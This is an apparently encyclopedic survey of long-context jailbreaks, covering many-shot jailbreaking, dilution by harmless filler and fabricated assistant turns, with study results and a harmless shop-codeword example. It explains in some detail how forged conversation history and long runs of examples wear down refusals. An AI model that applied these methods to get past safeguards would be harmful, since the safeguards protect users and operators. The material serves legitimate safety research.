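# Context poisoning and contextual distraction as jailbreaks in long conversations with language models

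## How a conversation reaches a language model, and where it can be tampered with

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, works by continuing whatever text it receives. That text usually holds far more than the user's latest message, and can include instructions from the company running the service, earlier questions and answers, web pages and files. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something it was trained or instructed to refuse.

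Context poisoning and contextual distraction work through the material around a request, whereas many other jailbreaks depend on the wording of a single message. In context poisoning, an attacker adds content that makes compliance look normal, agreed or already under way. In contextual distraction, an attacker weakens the model's refusal by surrounding the request with harmless material. Both depend on how software assembles a conversation before the model reads it, and on who can write each part.

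### From messages to a single text

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Conversation state*, this limit covers the input, the answer and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. By the mid-2020s, developers were reporting windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in some cases millions, which leaves room for several novels before the actual request.

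A person using a chatbot sees separate messages from two speakers, but the model receives one unbroken sequence. According to *Chat templates*, from Hugging Face, the company that maintains much of the software for running open models, the application supplies a list of messages, each with some content and a role. The role labels who is supposed to have written the message: "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the person asking, "assistant" for the model's own replies, and "tool" for material such as search results. A chat template then joins the messages, adding control tokens that mark where each one starts and its role.

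Templates vary between models, even between two models built on the same base. Most end the text with a marker that opens a new assistant message. The model's only information about the conversation, including whose turn it is, comes from this text. Hugging Face warns that without the marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

A model learns what the role labels mean from training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the text that usually appears under each label. System text is authoritative and never contains harmful requests. Assistant text shows the model following instructions within its limits on harmful output. User and tool text comes from elsewhere and can contain harmful requests, rudeness and typing errors. A model trained this way has seen few examples that would teach it to distrust text with the assistant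 label.

### An example: the garden shop's codeword

Jailbreak experiments use harmful requests. A harmless one is enough to explain them.

A garden shop runs an assistant on its website. The shop's instructions tell it to answer questions about plants and never to reveal the staff codeword, which they give as "heron". A customer asks how often to water a fern, and the assistant recommends once a week. The customer then asks for the codeword.

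At that moment, the model receives a single string. It starts with a marker that opens a system message, followed by the shop's instructions, which include the word "heron", and a closing marker. The rest of the conversation follows in order: a user marker and the question about the fern, an assistant marker and the advice to water once a week, then another user marker and the request for the codeword. The string ends with a marker that opens an assistant message. If all goes well, the model completes that message with a refusal.

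The codeword rule stands in for a trained refusal, but it is a sentence in the context, so later text can compete with it. A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack comes from training, so it can hold or fail even when nothing in the context states the rule. The codeword is therefore a better guide to how someone can arrange a context than to how firmly a trained refusal holds.

### Who keeps the history

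A chatbot can often refer to earlier messages only because the application stores the conversation and sends all of it again with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its API as stateless by default, so the caller supplies the full conversation history every time. OpenAI likewise calls each request "independent and stateless", though it offers ways to store the conversation. Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to store the messages themselves and select the relevant ones for each call, because a long conversation will not all fit in one call.

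So when the customer asks for the codeword, the shop's server sends the instructions and the fern exchange again. The model keeps no copy of its earlier answer, so if the server sent back different advice about the fern, the model would have nothing to compare it with. Anthropic says earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and the caller can write them. Developers have good reasons to do this, such as showing the model the format they want, but an attacker can also use it to supply answers the model never gave.

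Storing the conversation on the provider's side reduces the opportunities for tampering but doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic has a beta feature that stores a thread, so later requests carry only the new messages. OpenAI has a similar service, but its *Create a conversation* lets the caller start a stored conversation with items of the caller's choosing, up to 20 at a time, including items in the format of the model's own output. The model also still has to process the earlier material, and OpenAI bills all the previous tokens as input even when its servers link one response to the next.

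Anthropic's interface once let callers write the opening words of the model's next answer, a technique known as prefilling, and the model would continue from there. The interface now returns an error when callers try this with models after the Claude 4.5 generation. The restriction applies only to a final assistant message, so callers can still write the earlier ones.

### Who can write to which part

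| Writer | What they can put in the context | Usual role label |
|---|---|---|
| A chat user | Their own messages, pasted text, uploaded files | User |
| A programmer using the interface | Instructions, user messages, earlier assistant messages, tool results | Any |
| The author of a retrieved document | The text of a web page, email or file that the application fetches | Tool, or user if the application pastes it into a message |

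The shop's customer can write only in the user's turns, but can steer what the model says in the assistant's turns and can type something that looks like a role marker. A programmer with direct access has much more control. The shop's programmer already knows the codeword and has no need to extract it. Programmer access matters for requests that the model's provider wants refused no matter who asks.

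The third writer may have no contact with the service. Suppose the shop's assistant looks up ferns on a supplier's website, where the supplier has hidden a line telling any AI system to print its codeword. This is prompt injection, an attack carried in a third party's text, and the customer may have no part in it. Some writers also use the term for a user's message that overrides the developer's instructions. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised it in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, which gets round a model's safeguards, though the two can overlap. "Prompt injection" refers to where the text came from, so a fetched page could also be a case of "poisoning" or "distraction", which refer to what the text does once it is in the context.

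Developers try to manage this by ranking the sources of instructions. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) sets the order, from highest to lowest authority, as system, developer, user, assistant, tool, with "developer" covering what most people call the system prompt. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, gives every instruction an authority level under a "Chain of Command", as *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. It treats attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default, and any instructions inside them only as information, according to a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

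These rules deal with conflicting instructions, so they are well suited to the supplier's hidden line. They help less when the context contains an earlier answer in which the assistant gave out the codeword, or 50 pages about soil, because neither is an instruction.

### How models learn to refuse

Developers teach refusal after a model's main training, largely by example. A common kind of example has a request, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, and training makes the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a training method for safety over several turns, used 400 of these. The preferred replies were refusals with a median length of 14 words. All 400 were single exchanges. The paper explicitly assumed that the training would extend to longer conversations, but nothing in the data supported this.

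Safety prompts in larger public datasets also look short. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the preference data behind the open model Olmo 3. Of the 259,784 pairs, 26,706 concern safety. Some teach the model to decline dangerous requests, and others teach it to answer harmless questions that contain alarming words. The prompts in these safety pairs average 53.6 tokens, a few sentences at most. Even prompts in the long-context category average only 773.7 tokens.

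The examples used for guard models, which are separate classifiers that label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, are also short. The training set in *WildGuard* (2024) contains 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 pairs of one prompt and one response. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a median length of 14 tokens for ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, and 119 for a sample of WildJailbreak in which more than half the prompts were adversarial. These datasets are all public, but the large commercial laboratories do not publish their full refusal data, which may well contain long conversations.

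*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing has had the same bias towards isolated questions. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) found large gaps between single questions and longer conversations when it tested small multimodal models, which read images as well as text, after safety training on single exchanges. One model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 73.20 for safety on single questions and 26.94 over several turns. Another, trained on different data, fell from 73.53 to 23.81. These results may not carry over to the largest models, but they show that refusal learned on short exchanges can fail to transfer to longer ones.

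*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. Making a model without safety training more likely to start with a stock refusal was enough to bring its safety close to that of a model with such training. But once a reply has started in some other way, the training does little to bring it back to a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models in these terms. If that is right, an attacker only needs the earlier context to change how the reply begins.

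### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look for refusal inside the model. As a model processes text it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models. They averaged the activations just after the instruction and subtracted one average from the other:

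refusal direction = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This gave one candidate direction for every layer and token position they examined, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. Erasing that direction from the activations led the models to answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". The direction therefore affects whether the models refuse. Researchers can also measure whether the signal along it fades as a conversation grows.

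A single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks a model cannot perform. Each set had its own direction, and the typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of these directions increased refusals in much the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts. Removal was more selective, since models without the safety direction still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. None of the eleven sets tested a secret that an operator had told the model to keep, so the codeword refusal may not run along the safety direction.

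### What counts as a successful attack

Arditi and colleagues scored replies in two ways. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and they used a guard model to classify whether it was harmful. The codeword example shows why they needed both scores. If the assistant gives the customer the wrong codeword, "pelican", it has not refused, but the secret is safe. If it apologises at length and then says "heron", a search for stock phrases records a refusal even though the customer has the codeword.

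The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attack obtains the refused content, according to a stated judge. It counts a reply that gives the codeword "heron" and leaves out one that gives "pelican". If the only test for refusal is an apology, the non-refusal rate counts the "pelican" reply, which has no apology, and leaves out the "heron" reply, which has one. A simple program can check for a codeword, but a human or another model has to judge harmful content, and judges do not always agree.

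How often a model gives harmful answers also depends on which model is tested and whether it has a system prompt, the block of text at the top of the context. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that Qwen 14B Chat gave harmful answers to 9.5% of the HarmBench test requests with no attack at all. When they edited the refusal direction out of Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B Chat, the same edit gave 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it. These are old models, and the attack changed their weights, which a chat user cannot do, but removing the system prompt more than tripled the success rate on Llama and barely changed it on Qwen.

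### Telling poisoning from distraction

In a poisoned version of the shop's conversation, the history might show the assistant giving the codeword to an earlier customer, or agreeing that this customer is a member of staff. The new request then seems consistent with what came before. In a distracting version, the customer pastes in a very long article about ferns and asks for the codeword at the end. Nothing in the article suggests that sharing the codeword is acceptable, but the shop's rule and the request are now a tiny part of what the model is reading. A passage can lose influence as its share of the context shrinks, an effect known as dilution.

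An experimenter can distinguish distraction from poisoning by changing the content of the earlier conversation while keeping its length fixed. If equally long text with no sign of compliance weakens the refusal just as much, the cause is distraction. If replacing the earlier answers with refusals of the same length removes the effect, the cause is poisoning.

Many real cases will combine poisoning and distraction. A customer who asks 200 innocent questions about plants and gets 200 answers has made the conversation very long and has also built up a record of an assistant that never refuses. The difference matters for screening conversations, because a filter can look for a false answer that gives away the codeword, but the fern article contains nothing suspicious. The only suspicious sentence is the request at the end.

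## Many examples of compliance placed in the context

Many-shot jailbreaking is a form of context poisoning in which the attacker fills the conversation history with invented exchanges, often hundreds of them. In each one, a user asks for something the model would normally refuse, and the assistant provides it. The attacker puts the real request at the end. Researchers call each invented question and answer a "shot".

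Earlier researchers had tried this attack with a few examples of compliance. Using many examples became practical when context windows grew. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and by April 2024 some held 1,000,000 or more.

### How the examples change the answer

The attack relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights. If a list pairs "banana" with "yellow", "grass" with "green" and "blood" with "red", and ends with "sky", a language model will probably continue with "blue" without being told that the task is to name colours.

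Suppose a tester with direct access to the garden shop's model wants the codeword. The tester writes 100 earlier exchanges in which customers ask for things only staff should know, such as the alarm code or what the shop pays for its ferns, and the assistant tells them every time. The tester then adds the request for the codeword. As the model predicts how the next assistant message begins, the shop's rule makes a refusal more likely, but the 100 examples make a helpful answer more likely because every assistant message so far has been one.

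With one or two examples of compliance in the context, the model usually still refuses. Each further example makes compliance slightly more likely, and with enough of them the model gives the codeword. The examples don't need to include any argument that sharing secrets is allowed.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues ran the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all of which are now old. The plain form of the attack needed programmer access.

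One set of tests used yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy. About 128 shots were enough for all five models to give the undesirable answer nearly every time. This behavior is easy to elicit, since the model only has to produce one word. In another set, Claude 2.0 received harmless questions after examples in which the assistant insulted the user. The model gave insulting replies more than half the time after about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256.

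Requests for harmful help took more shots. These are the shares of harmful replies from Claude 2.0, by type of request:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

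The judge was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples, and it matched human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 replies. The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau, although the rate for discriminatory requests rose only about three points over the last increase in prompt length.

A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of jailbreak tests. With 128 shots, the success rate on Claude 2.0 was 31%, as judged by GPT-4. The best earlier attack in HarmBench's own results for that model reached 2%.

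The range of topics in the examples also mattered. The attack failed when the final request concerned deception and all the examples concerned discrimination, but it worked as well as before when the examples came from every category except deception. In most other categories, leaving out the target topic reduced success, but the success rate still rose with the number of examples. In the shop, 100 examples about the alarm code might suggest only that the code is public, whereas examples about alarm codes, prices and staff rotas suggest that the assistant will answer anything. An attacker therefore doesn't need an example of the answer they want, which matters most when that answer is dangerous knowledge they don't have.

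Anil and colleagues also found signs of in-context learning in the model's activations. They replaced the user and assistant labels with unrelated words and recorded the activations. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for the new words came to resemble those for the real labels, as the model used the context to identify who was speaking.

The 2024 rates are a poor guide to current models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (April 2026) reports that harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form had a 0% success rate on GPT-5.4. However, the paper studies prompts with few examples, so its result does not show how well several hundred would work.

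### The power law

A success rate is uninformative when nearly every attempt fails. It can stay at zero while the model moves steadily closer to answering. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable a harmful reply was, whether or not the model actually produced it. Their results fitted this formula:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

- **P** is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply to the final request.
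- **log** is the natural logarithm. The minus sign makes the value positive, so a lower value means a more probable reply.
- **E** is the average over many requests and sets of examples.
- **n** is the number of shots.
- **C** is the height of the curve above K at one shot.
- **α** (alpha) is the exponent, which sets how quickly the value falls as shots are added.
- **K** is the floor, the level the value approaches as the number of shots grows without limit.

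This is a power law because n is raised to a fixed power. When K is 0, it makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

In an invented case for the codeword, C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The exponent is −0.5, so the value is 8 divided by the square root of n, the number of shots. It is 8 at one shot, 8 ÷ 4 = 2 at 16 shots, and 8 ÷ 8 = 1 at 64 shots. For a single request, these values correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 3,000, 14% and 37%. The table shows what happens if a developer changes C or α.

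| Case | Value at 1 shot | Value at 16 | Value at 64 | Shots needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 8, α = 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 64 |
| C doubled to 16 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 256 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 2.83 | 4,096 |

Doubling C makes the attacker use four times as many shots, from 64 to 256. Halving α squares the number, from 64 to 4,096. At 300 tokens per shot, 256 shots take 76,800 tokens, which fits easily in many current context windows, while 4,096 shots take about 1.2 million. Raising K would have an even larger effect, because with K at 1, the value would stay above 1 however many shots the attacker added. It therefore matters whether fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, changes α or only C, which a later section discusses.

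The formula describes the probability of one particular reply, and a long reply is improbable word for word even from a model that readily complies. For the harmful requests on Claude 2.0, the measured values were in the hundreds, so they do not convert directly into success rates as the values for the one-word codeword do. The formula also fails at zero shots, where the value would be infinite. Anil and colleagues tested a version that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted number. This version stays finite at zero shots and fitted the personality tests well, even for small n.

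### Why a power law, and does size matter?

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when they gave examples from six ordinary question sets, on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense, to the model from which Claude 2.0 was fine-tuned. This is their main evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning used for a harmful purpose. If the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning rely on the same mechanism, a developer can't simply remove it. But the similar curves are weak evidence of this, since different processes can produce curves of the same shape.

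Anil and colleagues also worked out a simplified model in which a power law arises by itself. One component of the network averages information from all the examples and passes the result on to the final question. This average varies less from one set of examples to another as the number of examples, n, grows, so the gap between the expected success rate and its eventual limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. The calculation shows that a simple mechanism would be enough to produce a power law, but they left testing for it in real models to future work.

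The attack often needed fewer examples to work on larger models. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a larger α, so the attack improved faster with each added example. Anthropic suggested this is because larger models are better at in-context learning in general.

However, the paper's appendix reports a different result for an older model family with up to 52 billion parameters. A formula with the same exponent for every model size, in which size affects only the floor, accurately fit the results on two ordinary question sets, one on common misconceptions and one on school mathematics. That formula did not fit the psychopathy test, so neither version works for every test. These comparisons also kept the type of training roughly constant, whereas large commercial models now differ from small open ones in how much safety training they receive.

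### The attack as temporary fine-tuning

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation for why many-shot jailbreaks work better with more examples. They argued that processing N harmful examples has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them, except that the effect disappears when the context does.

The idea comes from research on simpler problems. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) discusses evidence that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to do something like this internally as they process examples. The evidence it cites comes from networks trained on random linear regression problems,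 which involve fitting a weighted sum to data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this account as one of two main theories of in-context learning. The other is that the examples serve as evidence about which task the model faces.

Chen and colleagues first placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They plotted these activations on a two-dimensional map built from harmful and harmless requests with no examples. With one example, the request was among the harmful requests on the map. With 2, 4 and 8 it was progressively further away, and with 16 it was among the harmless ones. The model's representation of the same words drifted as examples were added, which fits with a weakening refusal, though a position on this map is not the same thing as strength along the refusal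 direction described earlier.

They then offered a derivation. It begins with ordinary fine-tuning, which shifts the weights by a sum of gradients, one for each harmful example. Next comes a result from earlier work, by which the effect of context on a layer of the network can be rewritten as a small change to that layer's weights. The last step concerns Z, the model's internal state when it processes the request x with weights θ:

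Z*(x) := Z(x; θ − (η/N)·Σgᵢ)

Here Z* is the state after the examples, gᵢ is the gradient from the i-th harmful example, Σ adds up all N of them, and η (eta) is the size of the step. For a small step, calculus gives the approximate shift in the state:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N)·Σ(∇Z·gᵢ)

where ∇Z is how the state responds to a small change in the weights. Chen and colleagues conclude that the examples move the state in exactly the direction that fine-tuning would.

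The second formula follows from the first, but the first uses the symbol ":=", which marks a definition. It defines the state after the examples as the state of a model that has taken a fine-tuning step, so the state necessarily moves as fine-tuning would move it. The argument still needs to show that a model processing the examples ends up in that state. The earlier result about layers implies only that some change of weights would reproduce the effect of the context, not that this change matches the gradient from the harmful answers.

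Dividing by N causes a further problem. Similar examples have similar gradients, so the average over 16 of them is about the same as the gradient of one. With a fixed η, 16 similar examples should therefore move the state about as far as one does. But the theory has to account for the measured drift from 1 to 16 shots. It could if η grew with the number of examples, but nothing in the derivation implies that it should.

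The approximation also requires a small shift, but the measured drift runs all the way from the harmful region to the harmless one. An average doesn't depend on the order of the examples either, yet order has a strong effect in practice. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found a strong recency bias, meaning that the most recent examples had more influence.

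A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same 16 examples and check whether its activations match those of the original model with the examples in its context. Chen and colleagues did not run this test. They acknowledge in their limitations that the approximation leaves out details of the network and its safety training. Their defence is to append a single refusal after the request. It works well in their tests, but other theories would also predict that a refusal in the context encourages refusal.

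Their success rates give the theory mixed support. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 22.0% with 32 shots to 39.5% with 256, as judged by the guard model LlamaGuard-3. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots, whereas steady accumulation would have kept raising it. The paper's main results list the same 63.5% and 39.5% under a 32-shot setting, so it isn't clear which shot counts produced them. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 shots.

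The drift is a real finding about two small models. "Fine-tuning" is best read as an analogy for it.

### The examples as evidence

A rival account from September 2026 needs no change of weights, even an imaginary one. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, treat a safety-trained model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode. Training makes the harmful mode unlikely but does not remove it. Each example in the context is evidence about which mode applies, and the evidence adds up:

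log-odds of the harmful mode = starting log-odds + total evidence from the examples

Log-odds are another way to write a probability, with 0 meaning 50%. In a hypothetical case, the starting value is −4, or just under 2%, and each harmful example adds 0.5. After 8 examples the value is 0 and the two modes are equally likely. After 16 it is +4, or about 98%. Examples of safe behaviour, such as refusals, lower the value.

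This account explains some of what Anil and colleagues saw. Ten examples on one topic repeat much of the same evidence, so they should count for less than ten on different topics. The account is also consistent with the drift Chen and colleagues measured, since a model's growing inclination towards one mode would presumably show in its activations.

This account doesn't produce the power law so easily. If every example carries equal evidence, then once the harmful mode becomes the likelier one, each new example cuts the remaining chance of the safe mode by about the same factor, which is an exponential decline and much faster than a power law. To produce a power law, later examples would have to carry less evidence than earlier ones, which the account allows when examples overlap.

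To support the idea of two modes, Zhang and colleagues collected internal states from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, under different sets of examples. They tried sorting the states into one to four groups, and two groups gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. That is consistent with a safe mode and a harmful mode, but the two groups might partly reflect the different kinds of context the researchers supplied.

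### Whether the content of the examples matters

All these explanations assume that the examples work because their content is harmful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They chose 50 clearly harmful requests, ran every experiment five times with the examples in different orders, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

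To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their length, they first filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Success depended mainly on the length of the context and rose sharply close to the maximum. The set of 2,048 was not far ahead, which suggests that the number of examples does not drive the attack. That number mostly affected the context lengths at which success dipped.

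Then they changed the content:

- **Topic.** Examples on a single topic worked about as well as a varied set, contrary to the 2024 result. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may be because they took examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones.
- **Harmfulness.** Harmless questions and answers often worked as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they worked better.
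- **Format.** Continuous prose with no questions or answers was more effective than harmful examples on the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model.
- **Meaning.** On the Llama models, meaningless filler text matched or beat the harmful examples, and so did one harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times.

In the shop, this would mean that 500 answers about ferns, or even 500 copies of one answer, did as much to release the codeword as 500 answers giving away secrets. That result points to distraction under the earlier test, which changes the content and keeps the length fixed.

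This seriously challenges the idea that models simply copy the harmful behaviour they are shown. However, in the main experiments, Kim and colleagues also placed a malicious instruction at the top of the prompt, before the first example, so they measured how various kinds of text add to an existing jailbreak. With an ordinary instruction, the models resisted much better, and their main weakness was that attacks succeeded more often near the maximum length.

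Another of the study's results supports the in-context learning explanation. Before instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones on Llama-3.1-8B, as the theory predicts. After tuning, harmful examples became less effective and harmless ones more effective. Llama 3.1's developers had reported training it against many-shot jailbreaking. A long run of harmful answers may now act as a warning sign for the model, while a long run of harmless ones does not. If so, in-context learning still operates in the tuned model, and the training protects against the form of the attack that the developers knew about.

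Dai and Patel came to a different conclusion in June 2026, partly on the same model. They placed up to 128 examples in the conversation as earlier turns and cut each to 2,000 characters to limit differences in length. They kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the harmful share from none to all. They asked 1,404 harmful questions, each with two different samples of examples, and counted how often the model did not refuse, which may include some useless answers.

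Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B all complied more often as the share of harmful examples grew, so the content of the examples clearly mattered, which points to poisoning. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied at any mixture.

Dai and Patel also added harmless examples while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. This made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B comply less, even though the harmless examples came first, farther from the request, where examples have less influence. Adding harmless examples made no significant difference on OLMo-3.1-32B and raised compliance very slightly on GPT-OSS-20B.

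On Llama models, Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples help the attack, while Dai and Patel found that they hinder it. Length could be part of the reason. Dai and Patel's examples came to at most 256,000 characters, very roughly 64,000 tokens, well short of where Kim and colleagues saw the sharp rise. But Kim and colleagues found harmless examples more effective on the Llama models at every length, so length can't be the whole explanation. The malicious instruction is a more likely cause. Nobody has yet settled the question by testing both kinds of example on the same model, at the same lengths, with and without that instruction.

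Training also changes how harmless examples affect a model. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B saved at different stages of training. After the stage in which the model learns to imitate good answers, adding harmless examples to the context made it more likely to answer harmful questions. After the next stage, in which it learns to prefer some answers over others, the examples no longer had this effect. A long, harmless conversation might therefore weaken the refusals of one version of a model but not those of a later version.

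## Conversation history the model never wrote

Many-shot jailbreaking takes hundreds of invented exchanges, but other attacks need only one or a few false replies placed in the history under the assistant label. These replies make it look as though the model has already agreed to the request or begun to answer it, so they don't have to establish a pattern.

Suppose a tester with direct access to the garden shop's model makes up one earlier exchange, in which a customer mentions the staff codeword and the assistant offers to share it with members of the shop's loyalty scheme. The tester's new message accepts the offer. The model never made that offer, but it has no stored replies to check it against.

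A refusal would now contradict the previous turn, in which the model appears to agree to help. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dialogue Injection Attack* that ordinary text rarely shows someone agreeing to help and then refusing, so an agreement in the context makes a refusal less likely. The new message also looks innocent by itself, because "yes, please" contains no request that a model would normally refuse.

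### Does the model treat the false reply as its own?

The usual explanation is that a model treats text under the assistant label as its own and then stays consistent with it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested the first half of this with harmless mistakes, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui showed each of 14 open models the same mistake in the user's message and in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer in each case.

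blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

For example, a model that corrected 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could correct the same mistakes when a user appeared to have made them.

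Tsui also compared activations in two small models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found a direction that distinguished the two placements. Shifting the activations in that direction led the models to correct more of the mistakes in their own replies.

But the mistake's position changed along with the role label. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, whereas when it is in the model's own message, the model continues that message. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from position. The false offer in the shop is a finished message, so the model starts a new reply after it, and the effect there could be weaker.

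Models can also sometimes tell that a reply is not theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted replies that contradicted a model's usual preferences on trivial questions. When asked, some recent models identified part of the inserted text as not their own. They almost never mentioned it unprompted, but they often returned to their usual preference anyway. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model identified the text as inserted, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to them. The shop's assistant might therefore withdraw the false offer and refuse, without saying that the offer was false.

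### Four studies of false history

Researchers have tested false history in several forms:

- Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, introduced the Context Compliance Attack. It is the closest to the shop example, with one false reply that offers the refused material and a user who accepts.
- Meng and colleagues' Dialogue Injection Attack falsifies more of the context. It replaces the system text and adds exchanges in which the assistant promises never to refuse, along with a poor first answer that the user asks it to improve.
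- Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, took real conversations in which an easily jailbroken model, Qwen1.5-72B, had complied. They gave these to other models as their own history.
- Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Response Attack*, studied priming, in which an earlier reply influences a later one. They reworded each request more mildly, added a mildly harmful false reply, and followed it with a request for more.

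| Study | Models tested | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and Salem | 18, including GPT-4.5, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused content in any of five attempts, checked by hand, on 11 tasks | Some success on every model except two versions of Llama 2 |
| Meng and colleagues | 10, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | One attempt, judged by the guard model LlamaGuard-2 | 22.5% to 90.6%, taking the better of two versions for each model |
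| Hao and colleagues | 7, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | Up to six histories per request; two automated judges and most of five human reviewers must agree | 78% to 98.3% |
| Miao and colleagues | 8, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top score from GPT-4o as judge, in any of up to three attempts | 94.8% on average |

These percentages can't be used to rank the attacks because the studies used different requests and allowed different numbers of attempts. The choice of guard model also affects the measured success rate. On GPT-4o, the stronger version of the Dialogue Injection Attack succeeded 52.8% of the time when judged by LlamaGuard-2 and 73.9% when judged by LlamaGuard-3. The tested models are also old. Those in CHASE and the Dialogue Injection Attack date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest in the other two studies are from the first half of 2025.

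The Context Compliance Attack shows that some of these models needed little falsification to comply. Llama 3.1 8B produced the refused content on all 11 tasks and o1 on 6, mostly on the first attempt. But Russinovich and Salem did not report how often the models complied without the false reply, so the size of its effect is unknown. A model might do some of the tasks anyway, such as writing a rant about inflation with swearing.

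Miao and colleagues also tested many-shot jailbreaking on their eight models and found an average success rate of 6.7%. They suggest that a long list of openly harmful examples is more likely to trigger a model's safety training than one mild reply. This fits the evidence from the previous section that newer models may react to such lists as a warning sign.

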